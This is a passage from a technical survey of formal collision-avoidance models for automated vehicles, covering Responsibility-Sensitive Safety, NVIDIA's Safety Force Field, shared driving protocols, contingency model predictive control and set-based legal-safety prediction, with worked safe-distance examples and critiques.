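The first rule requires a definition of a safe distance. Definition 1 in the paper covers two cars travelling the same way in one lane, neither of which ever reverses. Their distance is safe if they cannot collide as long as

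- the front car brakes at no more than a_max,brake,
- the rear car accelerates at no more than a_max,accel during its response time ρ, and
- the rear car then brakes at a_min,brake or harder until it stops.

The rear car must be ready for the front car to brake as hard as a_max,brake (8 m/s² in the car-following example). The rear car's own braking must be at least a_min,brake (6 m/s²).

These limits allow infinitely many behaviours, but it is enough to check one per car. The front car is as far back as the limits allow at every moment if it brakes at 8 m/s² from the start. The rear car is as far forward as they allow at every moment if it accelerates at 2 m/s² for the whole response time and then brakes at only 6 m/s². Therefore, no other allowed pair of behaviours ever brings the cars closer together. Hasuo (2022) uses the same reduction in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*.

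The front car brakes harder, so once the rear car is the faster of the two, it stays faster until it stops. As in the pursuit game, the gap is therefore smallest either at the start or when both cars have stopped. Write v_r for the speed of the rear car and v_f for that of the front car. Subtracting the front car's stopping distance from the rear car's gives Lemma 2, the formula for the minimum safe distance:

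d_min = max{0, v_r ρ + ½ a_max,accel ρ² + (v_r + ρ a_max,accel)² / (2 a_min,brake) − v_f² / (2 a_max,brake)}

In the car-following example, the ego vehicle travels 15.25 m during its response time and 80.1 m while braking from 31 m/s, for a stopping distance of 95.3 m. Subtracting the lead car's 56.25 m leaves a safe distance of 39.1 m. The pursuit game without a response delay required 18.75 m, and the whole difference comes from the half-second before the ego vehicle brakes. RSS is therefore no more lenient about the car in front than the hostile definition with the same braking limits, but it is more lenient about vehicles behind and alongside.

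Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, used a theorem prover to verify that this rule is safe. They also proved that if the cars start even slightly closer together than the rule requires, some allowed behaviour leads to a collision. Both results also hold for two cars approaching each other in one lane, where both must brake. If each travels at 30 m/s and responds like the ego vehicle, they need 190.7 m between them.

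The formula requires that the front car can brake harder than the car behind. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, found that otherwise the formula can give a distance too short to prevent a collision partway through braking. If the ego vehicle brakes at 8 m/s² and the lead car at no more than 6 m/s², the formula gives a safe distance of 0.3 m, because the two cars' stopping distances are almost equal. But the ego vehicle is 4 m/s faster when it starts to brake and needs another two seconds to match the lead car's speed. By then it has gained 5 m on the lead car, so it would hit that car if it started 3 m behind. Koopman and colleagues add a second formula for such cases and use whichever distance is greater.

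### The proper response and its proof

In RSS, a situation is dangerous when the distance is less than the safe distance, even if no crash is imminent. The ego vehicle must then make a proper response. For the first 0.5 s, it may still accelerate at up to 2 m/s². After that, it must brake at 6 m/s² or harder until the distance is safe again. If it stops while the situation is still dangerous, it must not move off. The lead car must also not brake harder than 8 m/s².

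A proof by induction shows that a car following these rules never runs into the car in front. The proof divides the drive into stretches, each of which begins in a situation that is not dangerous.

1. The ego vehicle starts from rest, and it may move off only if the situation is not dangerous.
2. No collision can happen while the situation is not dangerous, because the gap has to fall below the safe distance before it can reach zero.
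3. If the situation becomes dangerous, the gap at that moment equals the safe distance. By definition, this leaves enough room for the ego vehicle to respond and stop, so no collision happens while it does.
4. The stretch ends when the distance is safe again or, if the ego vehicle has stopped in the meantime, when it moves off again. The next stretch therefore also begins in a situation that is not dangerous, and the argument continues from step 2.

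Step 3 fails if the lead car brakes harder than assumed. At 10 m/s², the lead car stops after 45 m instead of 56.25 m. An ego vehicle that was 39.1 m behind and accelerated during its response time then hits it at 11.6 m/s (42 km/h), even though it did everything RSS requires. It would have needed a gap of 50.3 m to avoid the collision.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe the choice of a_max,brake as a trade-off between soundness and usefulness. With a higher value, fewer real drivers will exceed the limit, but the ego vehicle has to drive more defensively. If the lead car could stop instantly, the safe distance would rise to 95.3 m, which is too much for normal traffic. They want regulators to set the values. If all drivers keep to the limits and respond properly, there are no collisions, an outcome they call utopia.

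### Why duties to several cars do not conflict

RSS checks the ego vehicle against each neighbour separately. Separate checks can miss a collision, as with the robot in the trash compactor, but RSS defines the duties so that they can be combined. Each neighbour to which the ego vehicle must respond sets an upper limit on the ego vehicle's acceleration, and obeying the lowest limit satisfies them all. If one neighbour allows it to accelerate at up to 1 m/s² and another requires it to brake at 6 m/s², it brakes at 6 m/s².

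The ego vehicle's only duty to the car behind is not to brake harder than 8 m/s², which it can fulfil while braking at 6 m/s² for the car in front. A small change to the duties could make them conflict. If a car also had to speed up a little whenever another came up fast behind it, the ego vehicle might have to accelerate for the car behind while braking for the car in front, which is impossible. The planner would then have to consider all the vehicles together, which would take much more computation, and a different kind of proof would be needed.

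RSS makes the follower responsible for keeping a safe distance, so Π_O excludes the hostile follower who never brakes and who raised the required gap to infinity. Such a driver may still hit the ego vehicle, but the follower is then responsible for the collision.

The rule does not always put the rear driver at fault. If the front car rolls backwards down a hill into the car behind, it is common sense that the front driver is at fault. RSS treats this as two cars moving towards each other, in which case both must brake.

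### Neighbouring lanes, junctions and hidden road users

On a multi-lane road, RSS treats a situation as dangerous only when two cars are too close both lengthwise and sideways, because they cannot collide otherwise. To find the safe sideways distance, RSS assumes that both cars accelerate towards each other during the response time and then brake their sideways motion. They must end up at least a small margin apart, because no moving car keeps a perfectly straight line. If the response time is 0.5 s, the sideways acceleration is at most 0.2 m/s² and the sideways braking is at least 0.8 m/s², two cars driving straight ahead need only 6 cm plus the margin. If one is already drifting towards the other at 0.5 m/s, they need 53 cm plus the margin.

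Who has to respond depends on which distance became unsafe last. Cars driving side by side are already too close lengthwise, so danger arises when they drift together. Each must then stop moving towards the other, though a car going straight has nothing to correct. When one car follows another, they are already too close sideways, so danger arises when the gap between them shrinks, and the car behind must brake. A driver who cuts in too closely therefore cannot make the driver behind responsible for responding. Strauss and Mitsch left a proof of the sideways rules to future work. Their lengthwise proofs rely on a car stopping before it reverses, whereas a car can switch from drifting left to drifting right without such a stop.

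At junctions, one route usually has priority. A driver on the other route is at a safe distance as long as they can still stop before entering the priority route. A green light gives priority, but a driver must still brake for a car stuck in the junction if there is room to do so. The rules for pedestrians follow the same pattern with different numbers. A pedestrian standing in a residential street who reacts within 0.5 s and can speed up and slow down at 2 m/s² needs 50 cm of space in every direction. A car with a green light may assume that a pedestrian waiting at a red light will stay on the pavement. If the pedestrian steps out when the car can no longer stop, the car is not responsible.

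Hidden road users require further assumptions. If the ego vehicle had to allow for a car travelling at any speed in every hidden spot, it could never pull out from behind a building. RSS therefore lets the vehicle assume that hidden road users keep to certain speeds, which depend on the place and on who has priority. It may also assume that the vehicles it can see are responding properly to those it cannot see.

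That last assumption can fail on a highway. Suppose the lead car blocks the ego vehicle's view of a broken-down car in the same lane. The ego vehicle follows at 39.1 m, because a lead car that responds properly will brake for the obstacle. But the lead driver swerves at the last moment, leaving the ego vehicle about 40 m from a stationary car. If the ego vehicle was accelerating and has no room to swerve, it may hit the stationary car at about 26 m/s. The ego vehicle is not responsible under RSS, and the lead driver, who broke the rules, was not part of the collision. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that such an accident may have no clearly responsible party, but they prove that it cannot happen if everyone follows the rules.

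### When another driver breaks the rules

The fifth rule applies when another driver fails to respond properly but the ego vehicle can still prevent the crash. Suppose a car in the next lane keeps drifting towards the ego vehicle. The ego vehicle's basic duty is only to avoid drifting towards that car, but if this would not prevent a collision, it must look for an evasive manoeuvre, such as braking or moving over. The manoeuvre must avoid the collision and restore a safe distance within a set time. It must also stay within the ego vehicle's own acceleration and braking limits, and begin in a way that meets its duties to everyone else, so that avoiding one accident does not cause another.

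To test a manoeuvre, the planner has to predict what the other driver will do. The usual limits are of little help because this driver is already ignoring the rules. RSS instead uses a "naive prediction", in which the other car keeps its present acceleration or, if it is slowing down, comes to a stop and stays there. Π_O thus shrinks from every behaviour within the limits to a single policy, which makes the guarantee much weaker. For example, if the ego vehicle brakes to let the drifting car go ahead, the other driver may notice the danger and brake too, and the two cars may still collide. RSS treats the fifth rule as an additional layer of protection that never overrides the basic duties, so the proof that there are no collisions when everyone follows the rules still holds.

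### Limits that the driver behind cannot know

How hard the car in front can brake depends on its tyres, its brakes and the strength of the driver's leg, none of which the ego vehicle can measure. Koopman and colleagues, whose work received funding from Mobileye's then parent company Intel, note that few vehicles can brake harder than 1 g (9.8 m/s²), but that some on public roads probably can.

The ego vehicle's own braking is uncertain too. Its brakes may be hot or wet, and it may be going downhill or round a bend, where the tyres need some of their grip for turning. Two cars on the same road can also have different grip. In snow, the lead car may brake on cleared tyre tracks while the follower, slightly to one side, slides on ice.

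In one calculation of safe distances, two cars travel at 25 m/s and the response time is 0.5 s. If the ego vehicle can brake at 0.6 g or more and the lead car at no more than 1 g, the safe distance is 40.5 m. If ice may limit the ego vehicle's braking to 0.05 g, the distance is 695.3 m. Assuming the worst case in all conditions would therefore keep cars almost 700 m apart even on dry roads in summer.

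Their remedy is to divide driving conditions into many small sets, such as "flat, dry road", each with its own limits and safety proof. The vehicle switches between sets as conditions change. They acknowledge that this does not remove the uncertainty. Each proof holds only if the vehicle has chosen the right set, which it can determine only with some probability.

Another approach is to estimate the limits from recorded driving. *SafeCast* (2025), which forecasts how nearby vehicles will move, infers acceleration and braking limits from their past trajectories and uses different settings for highways and cities. On highways it assumes a response time of 0.8 s, which would raise the safe distance in the car-following example from 39.1 m to 51.6 m. Limits estimated this way suit everyday traffic, but recorded driving rarely includes emergency braking, so the estimated braking limit may be too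 low for emergencies, when the ego vehicle needs the distance.

*ScenePilot* (2026) describes the RSS distances as intentionally conservative. This suits a safety guarantee but not test design, because engineers look for situations where a car could physically avoid a crash but the software under test fails to do so. The paper therefore derives a version of the distances from physical limits. The proof by Strauss and Mitsch shows that no shorter distance would be safe for given limits on the cars' behaviour, so the caution must come from those limits and from the assumption that both cars behave as badly as the limits allow at the same time.

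### What delayed measurements do to safety and blame

RSS gives the ego vehicle time to react, but assumes it knows everyone's current position and speed. In *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark*, Roohi, Kaur and colleagues (2018) rewrote the rules for cars whose measurements are slightly out of date. They argued informally that cars can then crash even if all of them follow the rules, and were unsure how to fix this.

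For two cars in one lane, one obvious remedy is to lengthen the response time to cover the age of the measurements. In the car-following example, each extra tenth of a second adds about 4 m to the safe distance. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) extends RSS to driving functions that run on computers outside the vehicle. Network delays could slow such a vehicle's reaction and so increase the distance it needs.

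Even with a longer response time, two cars may disagree about when one of them should have started braking, because each judges from its own measurements when the situation became dangerous. Roohi and colleagues leave open whether every accident then has at least one responsible party. They also found inconsistencies in the written rules. On their reading, a rear car that had stopped in a dangerous situation could never move forward again.

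### Blame and harm

A car can follow RSS and still help cause an accident between other cars. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, give the example of a driver who brakes repeatedly for no good reason. The car behind brakes each time, until a third car runs into that second car. The first driver is not responsible under RSS, because RSS considers only possible collisions between the ego vehicle and each of its neighbours.

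They formalize the point in deontic logic, the logic of obligations. They define refraining from an action as ensuring that one does not do it, although one could. Choosing not to refrain from an action is then the same as doing it. RSS does not require the ego vehicle to refrain from facilitating accidents between others, so in effect it permits the vehicle to facilitate them.

The third driver should have kept a safe distance, which would have prevented the accident. But RSS also has to work in traffic where some drivers break the rules, and the first driver's behaviour makes an accident more likely there.

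Formalising the rules also exposed problems with their wording. Read literally, the third rule forbids a car to proceed unless everyone else has given it the right of way. A car skidding into a junction cannot stop, so it could obey the rule only by making everyone else give way, which is beyond its control. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas instead require each car to make sure that it does not proceed without the right of way. They add a duty on the whole group to give someone the right of way, since otherwise everybody might wait forever. They did not formalise the fourth and fifth rules, which they found too vague.

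RSS can also assign blame to a driver whose departure from the proper response benefits other road users, a case raised in *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025). For example, a driver might brake less than RSS requires to give a lorry behind more room to stop. The paper proposes measuring responsibility instead by how far one agent's action reduces what the others can feasibly do.

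### A new rule for every kind of situation

The formula for following another car does not apply at a roundabout, so engineers have to derive and prove a separate rule for each kind of situation. Hasuo describes every such rule as a condition that the ego vehicle can check immediately, paired with a proper response. First, engineers must prove that if the condition holds, carrying out the response from that moment on avoids a collision. Second, they must prove that the response respects the five common-sense rules. The first proof assumes that other drivers behave responsibly, and the second gives those drivers grounds to assume the same of the ego vehicle, much as in a contract. The contract does not cover freak events, such as a comet stopping the lead car instantly.

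In the one-lane rule, the condition is that the gap exceeds the safe distance, and the response is to brake after the response time. Hasuo wants this braking to be comfortable and cites example values of 4 m/s² for it and 0.3 s for the response time. At 30 m/s, these values give a safe distance of 69.9 m, far more than 39.1 m despite the quicker response.

A vehicle complies with a set of rules if, at every moment, either some rule's condition holds or the vehicle is carrying out a rule's response that it began while that rule's condition held. Hasuo proves that a compliant vehicle never collides. But the proof requires rules for every situation the vehicle may meet, and proving even the one-lane rule takes some work.

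Some researchers reduce the work by building long proofs from short ones. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes a logic called dFHL, whose statements have the form

[P] α [Q] : S

This means that if P is true when the manoeuvre α begins, then α ends with Q true, and S is true throughout. For an RSS rule, P is the condition, α is the proper response and S is the absence of collisions. Q can express a goal, such as stopping at a particular place on the hard shoulder. The original rules do not ensure that a car reaches that place, since it could safely drive past. The proof splits the manoeuvre into lane changes and a final stop, then works backwards, so that the condition for each step becomes the goal of the step before. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) builds on the same logic for intersections. *Formal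 Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) uses the hard-shoulder example to model a vehicle's safety system in Event-B, a language for writing specifications in increasing detail.

A car can also use RSS before the list of rules is complete. Hasuo recommends a simplex architecture, in which a complex controller normally drives and a simple one carries out proper responses. A third program monitors the RSS conditions and switches to the simple controller when the vehicle is about to violate them. Nobody then has to prove anything about the complex controller, which may contain neural networks.

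Strauss and Mitsch derived a monitor from their proof. In a simulation, the monitor raised an alarm when a faulty controller accelerated for one time step too long. The alarm came early enough that a proper response would have prevented the collision that followed. In situations that no rule covers, the complex controller operates on a best-effort basis, without a guarantee.

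## All agents assumed able and willing to stop: NVIDIA's Safety Force Field and shared safe regions

RSS has five rules and needs a new formula for each kind of situation. The chip maker NVIDIA wanted a single rule for all of them. The rule in *An Introduction to the Safety Force Field* (Nistér, Lee and colleagues, 2019) is roughly that road users should carry out a safety procedure, or do something equally good, before it is too late. For a car, the safety procedure is to brake firmly to a stop. Π_O contains the policies that obey this rule, so the ego vehicle may assume that an oncoming driver will brake in time.

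Nistér and colleagues also start from the boxed-in car, which can be neither absolutely nor passively safe. They look instead for the smallest duty that would prevent all collisions if everyone fulfilled it. A designer may require more of a vehicle to allow for irresponsible drivers, but requiring less would leave collisions possible even if every driver did their duty.

### Claimed sets

On a graph with distance along the road on the horizontal axis and time on the vertical axis, a parked car appears as a vertical strip because its position never changes. A braking car appears as a curved strip that becomes vertical when the car stops.

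Drivers do not all brake equally hard, so the Safety Force Field uses two braking schedules. The safety procedure sets the least braking that satisfies the rule, and the maximum braking profile sets the most that anyone may use, which should be about the physical limit. The claimed set is every place and time the car could occupy between these two extremes. Suppose that both cars in the car-following example must brake at between 6 and 8 m/s². A car that starts braking at 30 m/s will then have travelled between 54 m and 63 m after 3 s, and its total stopping distance will be between 56.25 m and 75 m.

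Two claimed sets intersect if both cars could be in the same place at the same time. The ego vehicle's claimed set reaches 75 m ahead, and the lead car may stop after 56.25 m, so the sets just touch when the gap is 18.75 m. This is the same gap as in the worst-case game.

The two definitions differ completely for oncoming cars. If two cars approach each other at 30 m/s and both brake at 6 m/s², each needs 75 m to stop, so they must start braking by the time they are 150 m apart. Against a hostile oncoming driver in a single lane, no distance is enough, because that driver can keep going until the cars meet.

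| Assumption | Gap behind a lead car | Distance from an oncoming car |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile driver, no response time | 18.75 m | no distance is enough |
| Safety Force Field, no response time | 18.75 m | 150 m |
| RSS, response time of 0.5 s | 39.1 m | 190.7 m |

Nistér and colleagues leave response time out of the rule on purpose. They want a standard that outsiders can check by watching when a car starts to brake, and a car with a one-second delay should start braking at the same point as one with a delay of a tenth of a second. The slower car therefore has to send the brake command earlier, and its designers must allow for the other car coming closer and speeding up before the brakes respond. With a delay of 0.5 s and the usual acceleration of 2 m/s², this gives distances of 39.1 m and 190.7 m, the same as in RSS.

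### Why claimed sets must not grow

The full rule requires all agents to apply their safety procedure, or do something at least as good, before and whenever their claimed sets intersect. Nistér and colleagues prove by contradiction that agents that obey it never collide. Suppose two claimed sets are separate at first and later intersect. Both agents must have started their safety procedures before the sets intersected. From then on, neither set grew, so they could not have intersected. As long as the claimed sets stay apart, so do the cars, because a car's present position is part of its claimed set.

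The key premise is that a claimed set does not grow once the safety procedure begins. A car at 30 m/s that brakes at 7 m/s² for one second travels 26.5 m and slows to 23 m/s. Its stopping point, measured from where it started, now lies between 59.6 m and 70.6 m, inside the original range of 56.25 m to 75 m. If it holds its speed for that second instead, the far end of the range moves out to 105 m. If it brakes at 10 m/s², the near end moves back to 50 m, and a driver behind who relied on 56.25 m may no longer have room to stop.

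Some braking procedures violate this premise. If a procedure began with half a second of coasting, and the computer restarted that half-second at every recalculation, the claimed set would keep moving forward for as long as the car coasted. The computer has to track how much of the half-second has passed or leave the delay out of the procedure.

### Measuring the overlap

A lead car would only make matters worse by braking, so the rule has to allow actions that are at least as good as the safety procedure. Comparing actions requires a measure of how badly two claimed sets overlap, which Nistér and colleagues call the safety potential. The survey *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021) gives a formal definition. Write C₁(x₁) and C₂(x₂) for the claimed sets of two agents in states x₁ and x₂. The unsafe set is

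U = {(x₁, x₂) : C₁(x₁) ∩ C₂(x₂) ≠ ∅}

The safety potential ρ must be positive everywhere in U, and it must not rise while both agents apply their safety procedures.

One suitable choice for the potential ρ is the sum, over both cars, of the time between the first overlap and the moment the car would have stopped. If two oncoming cars at 30 m/s start braking 140 m apart, they meet after 3.7 s. Each would have needed another 1.3 s to stop, so ρ is 2.6 s. If they start braking 100 m apart, ρ is 5.8 s. Each car is moving at 7.7 m/s when they collide in the first case and 17.3 m/s in the second, so here the potential is proportional to the impact speed.

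The chain rule of calculus splits the change in ρ into one part for each agent:

dρ/dt = (∂ρ/∂x₁) · (dx₁/dt) + (∂ρ/∂x₂) · (dx₂/dt)

Each agent's controls affect only its own part of the sum. The precise rule requires each agent to keep its part at or below the value that its safety procedure would give. That value is never positive, because the safety procedure does not enlarge the claimed set. If both agents follow the rule, the sum is never positive, so a potential that starts at zero stays at zero. In practice, the potential should begin to rise slightly before the sets touch, so that the vehicle has something to react to. The "force field" is the gradient of ρ, which shows how each change in the vehicle's state would affect the danger.

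Familiar duties follow from this calculation without further rules. A following driver has to brake, while the lead driver may do anything except brake harder than the maximum. A driver cutting in too closely has to steer back but need not brake, since speeding up also reduces the overlap. The driver being cut off should brake and must not steer towards them. If other cars close in from both sides, the only option left may be the safety procedure, which is to brake hard and follow the road. That option is always available because it never increases the overlap with anyone, so, as in RSS, duties to several neighbours cannot conflict.

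In *DRIVE Labs*, Ng describes how NVIDIA uses the calculation in a vehicle. The software supervises the main driver, which may be a planner or a person, and overrules unsafe commands. From the commands at least as safe as the safety procedure, it picks the one closest to the original. It may steer onto the hard shoulder if sharp braking is not an option.

### From cars to pedestrians

The safety procedure also covers steering, and designers can define it differently for different places. In a car park, a car might go straight ahead or stay on its current turning circle while it brakes. On a highway, it should follow its lane. If it instead braked in a straight line on a bend with a radius of 500 m and took 75 m to stop, it would end up 5.6 m to the side, and its claimed set would cover part of the next lane.

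Other types of agent have other procedures. For a pedestrian who is not paying attention, Nistér and colleagues allow the procedure to be running in any direction as fast as possible. Such a pedestrian need not be willing to stop, and only the limit on running speed keeps the claimed set small. An ego vehicle travelling at 10 m/s needs 1.7 s to stop, and by then a pedestrian who can run at 4 m/s could be anywhere within 6.7 m. The claimed set is a circle that widens with time, and the proof still works because the circle calculated a moment later always lies inside the earlier one. As in passive safety, the check must end when the ego vehicle has stopped.

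NVIDIA has a separate check for pedestrians, called Last Safe Arrival, which does not assume that they see the car before it is in their path. For hidden road users, it assumes reasonable positions and speeds, much as RSS does.

The Safety Force Field leaves right of way to another layer of software. If a cyclist fails to give way, the ego vehicle must brake, even if it has a green light. Nistér and colleagues do not want basic collision avoidance to depend on reading a traffic light correctly. It usually doesn't have to, because a driver who can still stop before a junction has not claimed any part of it. A car on a side road travelling at 12 m/s and braking at 6 m/s² claims only the next 12 m.

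This separation also permits some inconsiderate driving. A vehicle travelling at 30 m/s has claimed the next 75 m, so the rule forbids a car to creep out of a driveway 40 m in front of it, which passive safety allowed. At 80 m the rule allows it, and the other driver then has to brake hard. The right-of-way layer is meant to prevent this. It defines yielding as not constraining the other driver, and leaving enough room to make that obvious.

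### Pushing into dense traffic

Nistér and colleagues argue that some ordinary driving, such as changing lanes in a traffic jam, is impossible under any rule that checks distances along and across the road separately and requires at least one of them to be safe. RSS fits their description of such a rule.

Suppose traffic is crawling at 2 m/s and the ego vehicle is pushing diagonally into the next lane. Its nose is already in that lane, a metre in front of another car's bumper, but its tail is still beside that car. The two cars therefore overlap when measured along the road and also when measured across it. RSS treats this as dangerous and requires the ego vehicle to stop moving sideways, which keeps it from completing the lane change. But at 2 m/s each car can stop within 33 cm, so their claimed sets do not touch and the Safety Force Field lets the ego vehicle continue.

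Ng adds that in a car park, or where lane markings are missing, it may not be clear which direction counts as sideways. Checking both directions together takes more computing power, which NVIDIA gets from graphics processors. NVIDIA sells these processors, so it has a commercial interest in the argument, but the geometric reasoning is valid regardless.

Mobileye replied within days with *Innovation Requires Originality* (2019), which calls the Safety Force Field a close replica of RSS with new names, such as "safety procedure" for "proper response". The paper points out that RSS also covers unstructured roads, but does not answer the argument about merging. Its main technical objection is that NVIDIA's paper does not specify the safety procedure beyond one example, which Mobileye considers too simple to produce useful driving.

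Mobileye is right about car following, where the two definitions give the same distance once they include the same response time. The definitions do differ for merging. The objection about the missing procedure also matters because every distance depends on that procedure. For example, the 18.75 m above comes from braking limits of 6 and 8 m/s², and the paper specifies neither.

### When one driver does not stop

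According to Ng, collisions are provably impossible if all road users comply and if the vehicle's perception and controls stay within their design margins. To keep perception within its margins, the software uses the worst values in each confidence interval, such as the highest plausible speed towards the ego vehicle. To handle outright errors, such as failing to detect a car, Nistér and colleagues propose running the calculation on three separate perception systems and allowing only the actions that most of them permit.

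Nothing comparable protects against drivers who do not comply. In NVIDIA's *Safety Force Field Sample*, a demonstration program for developers, the check assumes that all agents carry out a safety procedure, but only the ego vehicle corrects its controls. If an oncoming driver at 30 m/s never brakes, an ego vehicle that starts braking 150 m away is still moving at 12.4 m/s when the cars meet 2.9 s later.

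The ego vehicle has still kept its own contribution to the change in ρ at or below zero, so it has not added to the danger. Two cars that both comply cannot hit each other unless one first hits something else. A crash can stop a car much faster than its brakes could, exceeding the deceleration limit the driver behind relied on.

Suppose a line of cars is travelling at 30 m/s with gaps of 18.75 m. The first driver, the only one to break the rule, hits a stationary lorry and stops dead. The cars behind brake at 6 m/s². If each car stops where it crashes, the second hits the first at 26 m/s, the third hits the second at 21 m/s, and the fourth hits the third at 15 m/s. The fifth has exactly the 75 m it needs to stop.

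### One protocol for every car

Designers can rely on more than braking if every vehicle runs the same program. *Rules of the Road* (Cai, Phan-Minh and colleagues, 2020) defines a shared protocol for simulated cars that move from square to square on a grid of streets. In each time step, the cars on a stretch of road choose their actions in order, starting with the car furthest ahead. Every car's backup plan is to brake as hard as possible until it stops, and it may do this at any time without being at fault for what follows. No car may take an action that leaves itself or another car without a safe backup plan.

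In their simulations, a car moves at most three squares per step and can change its speed by one square per step, so a car travelling at a speed of three needs 2 + 1 = 3 squares to stop. Suppose two cars are travelling at this speed, with the follower on square 0 and the leader on square 4. If the leader brakes, it will stop on square 7. The follower may hold its speed for one more step, which takes it to square 3, because it can still stop on square 6. If the leader had started on square 3, the follower would have to slow down at once. The simulations include no response time because the follower already knows the leader's move.

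A lane change causes a conflict if two cars want the same square or if one would leave the other too little room to stop. A car that wants to change lanes sends a request to any conflicting car beside or behind it. The car with the most tokens wins, and a car that receives a request and loses must brake. A car gains a token each time it fails to make progress and loses all its tokens when it succeeds, so no car should have to wait forever.

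Cai and colleagues prove that the cars never collide. All cars start with a safe backup plan, and the protocol always gives them at least one action that causes no collision and leaves everyone's backup plan safe. After each step, the cars are therefore in the same position as at the start. The proof requires that

- all cars have the same known dynamics and follow the protocol,
- each car knows the positions and intentions of the cars near it,
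- messages always arrive correctly, and
- every junction has traffic lights, which all cars can read.

Cars could avoid collisions by never moving, so Cai and colleagues also prove that every car eventually reaches its destination. This guarantee holds only in very light traffic, because cars can block each other all the way round a city block. The whole network must have fewer than M − 1 cars, where M is the number of squares in the smallest loop, not counting junctions. If that loop has 20 such squares, the guarantee covers at most 18 cars.

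They ran 100 simulations of 250 steps on each of three maps: a straight road, small city blocks and large city blocks. There were no collisions. Traffic was denser than the second guarantee allows, but the cars never became permanently stuck. By the end, an average of 77% of cars had arrived on the straight road, 36% in the small blocks and 43% in the large ones. The protocol does not yet cover pedestrians, cyclists or imperfect sensors.

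Every simulated car obeyed the protocol, but the proof suggests what a disobedient one could do. A car that lied about its tokens would win every conflict. It would still have to pass the safety check before changing lanes, and the losers would brake, so nobody would crash, though others might wait forever. A car that lost a conflict and changed lanes anyway would do more harm, because it could land on the same square as another car, or so close in front of it that the other car's backup plan no longer worked.

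### Safe regions that others can work out

Messages between agents can be late or get lost. The method in *Decentralized Contingency MPC based on Safe Sets for Nonlinear Multi-agent Collision Avoidance* (Studt and Schildbach, May 2026) does not use them. It uses model predictive control (MPC), in which a computer plans several steps ahead, carries out only the first step and then plans again. Each agent makes two plans that begin with the same action. The nominal plan leads towards the agent's goal, and the contingency plan brings it to rest inside its safe region, a circle around the agent. If the safe regions never overlap and every agent stays inside its own, no two agents can collide.

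All agents use the same rule to calculate their circles from their position and speed, so each can work out the others' circles by observing them. In the simulations, an agent with a radius of 20 cm moving at 3 m/s has a circle with a radius of 1.8 m.

As two agents approach each other, the circles for their next positions will eventually overlap. Studt and Schildbach therefore use a "freeze-or-shift" rule. If none of the new circles overlap, all agents adopt them. Otherwise, an agent keeps its old circle if its new one would overlap either the new or the old circle of another agent, and the remaining agents adopt their new circles. An agent that keeps its old circle has to slow down, because it must be able to stop inside it. At the lower speed, its new circle is smaller and may no longer overlap another agent's.

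An agent cannot know in advance whether it will have to keep its circle. The planner therefore accepts a contingency plan only if the rest of the plan would fit inside either circle after the first step, so the agent always has a valid plan left. Studt and Schildbach prove that if all agents start with separate circles and workable plans, they never run out of plans and never collide. The proof assumes that every agent moves exactly as its model predicts, measures the others' states without error, follows the same rules and updates at the same instant. It does not guarantee that agents reach their goals, and they may block each other permanently.

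In simulations with 5, 10 and 20 agents among obstacles, none of the agents collided. In another test, a group passed through a narrow gap, and agents had to keep an old circle only three times. In a third, three agents joined during the run and one left. The planner has to produce a new plan every 100 milliseconds, but with 20 agents each plan took 162 milliseconds on average on a fast desktop computer, although Studt and Schildbach had not optimised the program.

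The method also requires each agent to see all the others and remember their previous circles. A newcomer lacks this memory, so it can join only just after everyone has adopted new circles. A follow-up, *Provably Safe Decentralized Contingency MPC under State-Only Information and Limited Sensing* (August, Studt and Schildbach, 2026), removes both requirements. While two agents' circles are apart, each agent calculates a dividing line halfway between them. If the circles later overlap, each agent stays on its own side of the last line it calculated. Its safe region is then the part of its present circle on that side, and others can allow for the whole circle without knowing its history. An agent needs to see only as far as twice the largest possible radius.

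They tested this on a simulated 20 m by 20 m crossroads, using small vehicles with a radius of 40 cm and a top speed of 3 m/s. The largest circle had a radius of 3.25 m, so each vehicle could see 6.5 m. A new vehicle arrived every two seconds if there was room, and went straight on or turned without sharing its route with the others. All 50 vehicles got through. The smallest distance between the centres of any two vehicles was 1.026 m, and they would have collided at 0.8 m.

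The dividing line works only if both vehicles put it in the same place. Suppose two vehicles with the largest circles are 7 m apart, but each estimates the distance as 7.5 m. Each then draws the line 25 cm too far from itself, so both treat the same half-metre strip as their own. The August proof still assumes exact models and that vehicles always detect each other when their circles overlap.

Neither paper simulates an agent that breaks the rules. Suppose two of the small vehicles are driving straight at each other at 3 m/s and their circles are about to touch. If one brakes at its limit of 2 m/s² and the other breaks the rules and keeps going, they collide after 1.2 s. The braking vehicle is still moving at 0.6 m/s, so it has lost even passive safety. Because the proofs treat each pair of agents separately, two agents that both follow the rules still cannot hit each other, unless a crash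 pushes one of them out of its region.

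## Other agents allowed anything the traffic rules permit: set-based prediction and fail-safe plans

Traffic law limits what all road users may do, whatever software they run. Matthias Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich takes its assumptions about other agents from the law. The group aims for legal safety, meaning that the ego vehicle never collides with anyone whose behaviour is physically possible and lawful. If another driver breaks the rules and a crash follows, the ego vehicle is not responsible.

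*Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants and its Applications to Safe Motion Planning* (Koschi, 2021) describes the method in detail. The rules come from the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, on which 78 countries base safe driving. Engineers don't have to program the whole convention, because Π_O starts as everything physically possible and each rule only removes possibilities. Leaving out a rule therefore makes the ego vehicle more cautious but no less safe.

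### Four predictions for an oncoming car

Koschi compares four kinds of behaviour that a planner might try to predict. They differ most clearly on a two-lane road where the ego vehicle plans to pass an oncoming car. In this example, both cars travel at 30 m/s.

If the other driver's actual future behaviour were known, a planner would need no safety margin. But nobody can know it, and even the driver may suddenly change their mind.

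The physically feasible behaviours include a swerve. A car that can accelerate sideways at 8 m/s² moves over one 3.5 m lane width in just under a second, while the gap between the two cars shrinks by 56 m. The oncoming car could therefore always reach the ego vehicle's lane before they have passed, so a planner that allows for such a swerve can never safely pass an oncoming car on such a road.

The oncoming car will most likely stay in its lane at its present speed. Passing is easy in that case, but if the driver does something else, the ego vehicle may no longer be able to avoid a crash.

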